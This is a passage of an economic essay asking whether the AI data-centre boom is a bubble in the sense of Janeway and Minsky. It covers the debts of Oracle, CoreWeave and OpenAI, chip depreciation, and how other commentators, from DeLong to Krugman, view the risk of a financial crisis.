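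In June, Oracle expected only 12 per cent of its contracted revenue within twelve months, according to The Star's *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt* (2026). OpenAI's contract, originally worth $300 billion, would be nearly half of Oracle's $664 billion in contracted revenue if most of that contract is still outstanding. Oracle is borrowing to build data centres for OpenAI, which depends on its own investors for the money to pay Oracle.

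CoreWeave is harder to classify, but it is probably a speculative borrower. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion and net interest expense of $846 million, or 23% of revenue. The company's adjusted operating margin has only just reached double digits, so its operating profit does not cover the interest. But that profit is measured after subtracting depreciation, an accounting charge for equipment wearing out that uses no cash that quarter. Depreciation on $20 billion of equipment with a six-year life would be about $830 million a quarter, more than the $709 million loss, and CoreWeave probably has more equipment than that. So it can probably pay its interest in cash, but doing so leaves too little to replace its chips.

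CoreWeave also plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 on revenue of about $13 billion. Even if it had no running costs, it would need at least $23 billion in outside funding.

OpenAI comes closest to Ponzi finance, since it expects to burn $85 billion of cash over this year and next. But much of its funding comes from selling shares, on which it owes no interest, so Minsky's survival constraint describes its position better. If it raised the whole $85 billion by selling shares at the $1.25 trillion valuation it is seeking, which includes the new money, it would have to sell about 7 per cent of the company. At a fifth of that valuation, it would have to sell about a third. A fall in AI share prices could therefore threaten OpenAI even if its customers kept paying, and then threaten the companies that borrowed to build for it.

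Lenders do not seem as relaxed as they were in 2006. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". Oracle's shares had fallen by more than half from their peak, then rose by 11 per cent when the company capped its fundraising. At the height of a Ponzi phase, investors would be more likely to reward a company for borrowing more.

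### Would an early bust do less harm?

In November 2025 Janeway argued that an earlier market correction might help the wider economy, though it would hurt those who had bought at the peak. It could stop companies from building data centres that would become stranded assets, unable to earn back their cost. It would also prevent risky borrowing that might end in a crash. He expected a productive AI bubble only years after the present one had cooled.

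Events since then have supported the point about borrowing. If the boom had ended that month, investors would not have bought most of the $305 billion of hyperscaler bonds issued since, and Oracle would owe less. Governments may also be less able to help after a later crash. Minsky thought that large public deficits limit the damage from a crisis because they support incomes, keep cash flowing to indebted firms and give frightened investors safe bonds to buy. The Bank of England warns that rising public debt is reducing governments' capacity to respond to shocks.

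Janeway's point about stranded assets is in tension with his idea of a productive bubble, which relies on the surplus that investors leave behind. An early bust prevents useful surplus as well as waste.

One objection to the comparison is that chips wear out much faster than railway track or fibre. If a company divides its spending as Google does, $65 of every $100 goes on equipment with a life of about six years. After five idle years, only about $11 of that $65 would be left on the books. The buildings and power connections would last longer, but a late AI bust would leave much less behind than the railway or internet crashes did. That makes the AI boom harder to call a productive bubble and strengthens Janeway's case for stopping early, because the waste would bring fewer benefits later.

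Short-lived chips also make debt more dangerous. If the firm in the earlier example had spent its $10 billion on chips with a six-year life, after three years it would owe $7 billion on equipment worth about $5 billion on its books. After six years it would owe $4 billion on equipment worth nothing, despite having made every payment. To repay the loan before the chips wore out, it would need nearly $2.5 billion of cash flow in the first year instead of $1.8 billion. A glut of chips should at least clear within a few years, whereas America's surplus railway lines held down prices for decades.

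The hyperscalers' profits are a better reason to doubt Janeway's fear of a leveraged crash. If the four largest companies halved their planned 2026 spending, they would save about $365 billion a year, and they could write off many data centres without defaulting. Shareholders have already absorbed large losses. Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, and prices only partly recovered, but the Bank of England found little spillover into other markets.

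But if hyperscalers cut spending, other companies would lose income. CoreWeave depends on Microsoft, and chipmakers and builders depend on all of them, so the companies best able to survive a bust could still spread it to weaker ones. The hyperscalers also may not be able to keep paying for everything. The Institute for New Economic Thinking quotes a projection that their cash flows and high-grade bonds could probably cover all the data-centre funding needed in 2026, about $700 billion, but not the $1.4 trillion or more needed in 2030.

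A crash in November 2025 would have prevented some bad loans, but it would also have kept some data centres that customers now pay to use from being built. Janeway did not account for this loss. Anthropic could not have served its new customers without much more computing capacity.

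## How do his warnings compare with those of other commentators?

Many commentators called AI a bubble in November 2025, and Janeway was one of the less gloomy. The others agreed that investors were paying too much, but they disagreed about what the spending would leave behind and whether its end would bring down banks as well as share prices. The main argument against all of them is that AI revenue began to surge a few months later.

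### Those closest to Janeway

In *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*, DeLong praised Janeway's November column but called it "greatly oversimplified". DeLong sees only half of the boom as a familiar productive bubble, with con artists, reckless builders, useful networks that lose money for their owners, and a few sound businesses. The other half is new to him, and he admits to being "largely at sea".

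One new element is that the biggest technology companies are investing out of fear that a rival with a better model could take away their very profitable businesses. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year from web search and expects to lose half of it if it falls behind in AI. It then makes sense to spend up to $25 billion a year on keeping up, even if the AI never brings in a new customer. Janeway's question about AI revenue doesn't capture this benefit, because the protected profits still appear as search profits. But if three companies each spend $25 billion a year to defend themselves against the other two, their combined $75 billion a year may leave their competitive positions unchanged.

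DeLong also thinks that most of the gains will go to users, because being able to question a database in plain English could be as useful as the spreadsheet, but competition will keep the price low. He shares Janeway's argument about pricing but is more optimistic, because customers gain what investors lose. A month later, in *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse*, DeLong (2025) predicted that proprietary LLMs would be "lousy businesses" but that the spending would leave "useful compost", such as better power grids, reusable chips and free software. In March, in *Rashomon-AI*, DeLong (2026) was still asking where the money for the data centres would come from. Investors clearly disagree with him about Anthropic, but the company has yet to report an operating profit for a quarter that includes all its costs, so he may still be right.

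Simon Johnson and Piero Novelli reached a similar diagnosis in November 2025. Johnson is a Nobel laureate in economics, and Novelli chairs the supervisory board of the stock-exchange company Euronext. They asked three questions about the boom, inspired by Charles Kindleberger's 1978 history of financial manias. The first two, which are close to Janeway's focus and locus, are whether anyone is building something real and whether debt is paying for it. They answered yes to the first and partly to the second. They were already uneasy about Meta's Hyperion data centre, for which a special purpose vehicle off Meta's balance sheet had raised $27 billion.

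Their third question, how people will use the technology, has no counterpart in Janeway's scheme. Executives at large companies told them that AI would save money, but almost none could confidently name a new source of revenue. A bank that processes its documents with half the staff is more productive, but the wider economy gains much less if the people it lays off can't find good work. So a boom could pass Janeway's test of focus and still disappoint most people.

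Johnson and Novelli conclude that no country, company or citizen will benefit from sitting out the boom, because those who wait won't build skills or influence the rules. This conflicts less than it seems to with Janeway's hope for an early correction, because their advice is mainly for people who use AI and his concern is with people who pay to build it. A hospital can learn to use AI without owning a data centre or Nvidia shares. Their case is strongest for governments, since technical standards are hard to change later. It is weaker for companies, because in Janeway's history many of the winners arrived after the crash and used the cheap capacity.

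### Could a fall in share prices cause a financial crisis?

Hilary Allen's *Will the AI Bubble Trigger a Financial Crisis?* (2025) challenges Janeway's distinction between share bubbles and credit bubbles. Allen, a law professor at American University, argues that even if AI companies have borrowed little, the investors who hold their shares may have borrowed a lot.

Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $300 million to buy technology shares. Its lender requires the fund's own money to be at least a quarter of the total. If the shares fall by 10 per cent, they are worth $360 million and the fund's stake is $60 million. To get back to a quarter, it has to sell $120 million of shares, a third of what it holds. Those sales push prices down further, which forces other funds to sell. If prices fall by more than 25 per cent before the fund sells its shares, it can't repay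 its lender in full.

Funds that need cash may also sell other assets, so the trouble can spread to markets unrelated to AI. Allen quotes figures showing that hedge-fund borrowing had reached a record $6.2 trillion, and that banks had lent $1.7 trillion, or 13 per cent of their loans, to non-bank financial companies. She expects crypto prices to fall along with technology shares. Issuers of stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value, might then have to withdraw their deposits from banks and sell government bonds.

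Allen and Janeway agree that borrowing does the damage, but they disagree, mainly about how much investors in shares have borrowed. Janeway assumes that these investors have at most about one dollar of debt for each dollar of their own, while the fund in the example has three. Allen points out that a share bubble built on borrowed money came before the Great Depression. If she is right about today's funds, looking at how AI companies raise money is not enough to apply Janeway's test of locus.

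The fall in technology shares in November 2026 partly tested Allen's mechanism, and the Bank of England found little spillover. That is some evidence that the funds were less exposed than she feared, but a deeper fall could still set off the chain of sales. Allen thought the financial system might well cope, especially if the bubble deflated slowly. Krugman (2026), in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, points out that the Nasdaq's 70 per cent fall in the dot-com bust did not happen all at once.

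In *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*, the Chicago economist Raghuram Rajan (2026) worries more about the AI companies' own debts. He lists several things that could interrupt their income. Faster chips could make existing data centres uncompetitive, progress in LLMs could stall, and local governments could block construction. A deadly cyberattack or mass lay-offs could bring strict regulation. He also thinks a shortage of computing could hurt demand, because a company won't reorganise itself around a service it may not be able to get at a reasonable price.

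Rajan's most useful addition to Janeway's argument is that a halt in construction would hurt chipmakers but could help companies that already have computing capacity. They could stop training ever larger models, which give them only a brief lead, and sell the capacity to customers instead. So an end to building would not necessarily start the price war that Janeway fears. Rajan expects AI to pay off eventually, though some providers won't survive, and he does not forecast a financial crisis.

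L. Randall Wray does forecast a crash. In *Minsky's Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash*, he said that the economy was on the edge of one that might be bigger than the 2008 crash and might even become a depression. This is his own forecast, not the position of the Levy Economics Institute, where he works and where Minsky spent his last years. Wray also spoke at the May 2026 conference where Janeway gave his lecture on Keynes and Minsky.

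Wray bases his case on how the companies raise money. He lists off-balance-sheet vehicles, risky debt repackaged for pension funds, circular deals and payment-in-kind loans, and says that the same practices led to the 2008 crisis. The payment-in-kind loans matter most for the comparison with Janeway, who treats them as the mark of a Ponzi phase. If they are now common in AI lending, Janeway ought to agree with Wray, but Wray gives no figure for how common they are.

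Wray also said that nobody expected massive AI revenue within the next few years, but Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. His worry about OpenAI looks better founded. He cited a projection that its losses would grow from $9 billion to $47 billion by 2028, and its operating loss in that same quarter was about $13.5 billion.

Wray thinks AI could be dangerous even if it succeeds. If it made goods almost free, companies would have less revenue to pay debts that are fixed in dollars. Janeway describes the same mechanism in his June column, recalling how falling prices and fixed debts reinforced each other in 1930–33. But this would require prices to collapse across the economy, not just the price of AI.

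A recession is much easier to foresee than a financial crisis. According to Wray, AI-related spending accounted for 40 per cent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. Only increases in spending add to growth, so if companies held their spending steady, this contribution would drop to zero, even if no bank failed.

### Will the boom leave anything useful?

Servaas Storm, the Delft economist who wrote the INET article on scaling, set out the bleakest view of the technology in a longer paper in December 2025. He argued that scaling, which means improving LLMs by adding data, chips and money, must fail because LLMs only match patterns and will always make errors. He also expected costs to exceed revenue, and debts to outlast the chips, which would be obsolete within two or three years.

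Storm is more hopeful about specialised AI tools, such as those for protein research. He thinks they don't need giant data centres and will probably pay off. If he is right, speculators are funding the wrong kind of AI, so the present bubble is not productive in Janeway's sense, even if AI makes the economy more productive. Janeway also saw small models, trained on carefully chosen data for well-defined tasks, as an alternative to LLMs.

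That division has held up badly. Storm counted code generation among the specialised tools, and DeLong called programming assistants the best example of a small model with a sound business. Coding did become a big business, but the agents customers rushed to buy run on large general-purpose models. Storm's technical argument has held up even worse. He cited an Apple study in which leading models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with discs and pegs, even when the researchers gave them the method. A year later, Thompson and Lee (2026), in *How to Sound Like an Expert in the 5 Biggest AI Debates*, mentioned in passing that AI companies were using their internal models to solve Millennium Problems, some of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

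None of this guarantees a profit, so Storm's financial arguments need a separate answer. Two of them are in tension. He expects an oversupply of LLM services, but he also expects shortages of workers, transformers and grid connections to increase the time needed to build a large data centre from about two years to seven or more. Those delays would hurt companies that had borrowed to build, but they would also limit supply and support prices for other providers.

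Wray (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also denies that the bubble is productive. He argues that the dot-com boom left cable that people eventually used, but that the AI boom will leave "waste and destruction". In his conference talk, he said that the chips would soon be obsolete, leaving only the warehouses.

So far, rental prices do not support such a short life. The price of renting an H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022, rose by more than 50 per cent between December 2025 and November 2026, according to figures from the economist Jason Furman quoted in *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* (Thompson, 2026). By Storm's reckoning, the chip should have been almost worthless by then. But old chips keep their value while computing is scarce, and the fall in rents for newer chips in November suggests the scarcity may be easing. In a glut, owners would switch off the oldest and least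 efficient chips first.

So the case for calling the bubble productive has to rest on what DeLong calls compost, which includes power grids and free software as well as used equipment. The chips alone are not enough, whereas the track was enough for Janeway's case for the railways. Some of the compost could be very valuable, but it is much harder to show that only a bubble would have paid for it.

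| Writer | Is it a bubble? | Will it leave something useful? | Will its end cause a financial crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janeway | Yes | Perhaps, after a long delay | It depends on the debt |
| DeLong | Half a familiar one | Yes, mostly for users | Possible, but not the likeliest outcome |
| Johnson and Novelli | A speculative boom | It depends on how people use it | No forecast, but credit exposure is growing |
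| Allen | Yes | Not discussed | It could, through investors' borrowing |
| Rajan | Euphoria that may be unfounded | Yes, eventually | No forecast, but some firms won't survive |
| Wray | Yes | Very little | Yes, possibly a depression |
| Storm | Yes | Specialised tools, which don't need the data centres | Yes, a debt crisis |

### Does fast-growing revenue defeat the bubble thesis?

The American journalist Derek Thompson was certain in 2025 that AI was a bubble. He drew on the economist Carlota Perez, who argued that speculators overbuild each major new technology before a crash and then a golden age. Her account is close to Janeway's history, and it assumes that spending runs ahead of revenue. In March, Thompson (2026) explained in *‘Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question.’* why he was now less sure. After the release of new AI agents, Anthropic's revenue had doubled in two months. Stripe,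 a payments company, said AI companies were growing revenue faster than any earlier generation of companies it had seen.

When Thompson asked Paul Kedrosky, an investor and writer, to convince him again, Kedrosky said that companies would build more than could earn enough to repay the debt, as they had with railways. He had never doubted that AI was important. Railways were also a very good idea, he said, yet roughly half the track laid at the peak of the boom was later abandoned. Each railway builder had accepted losses because it hoped to be one of the few left at the end. Kedrosky hears the same reasoning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expects only one to three companies to remain. He also thought the agent boom might be a "sugar high", with growth slowing sharply once most software engineers had adopted the tools.

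Thompson's evidence seriously weakens Janeway's premise that the profitable uses of a technology arrive long after the infrastructure. It does not weaken his argument that competition will push prices towards marginal cost, because revenue can grow quickly at prices that never pay back the investment. It also does not show whether the borrowers can repay. Kedrosky's reply relies on both of these limitations. He also gives a reason, which Janeway's account of a price war lacks, for companies to keep building while they lose money.

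Later figures give some support to the sugar-high theory. In May Thompson described a "reality check" after businesses had spent months running up large token bills. Growth at Anthropic and OpenAI has slowed since. But price cuts explain part of the slowdown, and Anthropic's third-quarter growth rate of 47 per cent would still more than quadruple a company's revenue if sustained for a year.

By mid-November Nvidia had lost nearly 40 per cent of its market value since October, but Thompson still thought the boom looked nothing like the dot-com bubble. He also admitted that the bubble case had become easy to make. Borrowing costs were rising, the AI companies' growth was slowing, and the elections might have strengthened AI's opponents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also just resigned, although he was back in charge by 23 November. In *Framing the AI Moment, and What We Got Wrong*,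 Kedrosky (2026) kept to his view that credit, property, technology and government were driving the bubble at once. He admitted only that he had underestimated how entangled the bubble would become with government, which he thinks has made it more fragile.

Thompson's best remaining argument is about share prices. Dot-com favourites had traded at several hundred times their earnings, whereas Nvidia was trading at less than 13 times. He also quotes Furman's calculation that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had risen by about 135 per cent since the end of 2019, while earnings had risen by about 125 per cent. Krugman instead sees a bubble in the value of all American shares relative to GDP, which in September was well above its dot-com peak.

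Both measures can be right. If shares trade at 20 times earnings and profits rise from 5 to 8 per cent of GDP, the stock market grows from 100 to 160 per cent of GDP without becoming more expensive relative to profits. The disagreement is then over whether the profits will last. Krugman doubts that AI companies will keep them, because Chinese models that anyone can download offer most of the performance at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia's low share price relative to earnings doesn't prove the stock is safe either, because those earnings come from the spending in dispute. If its customers cut their orders and its profits halved, a share that trades at 13 times earnings would trade at 26 times earnings at the same price.
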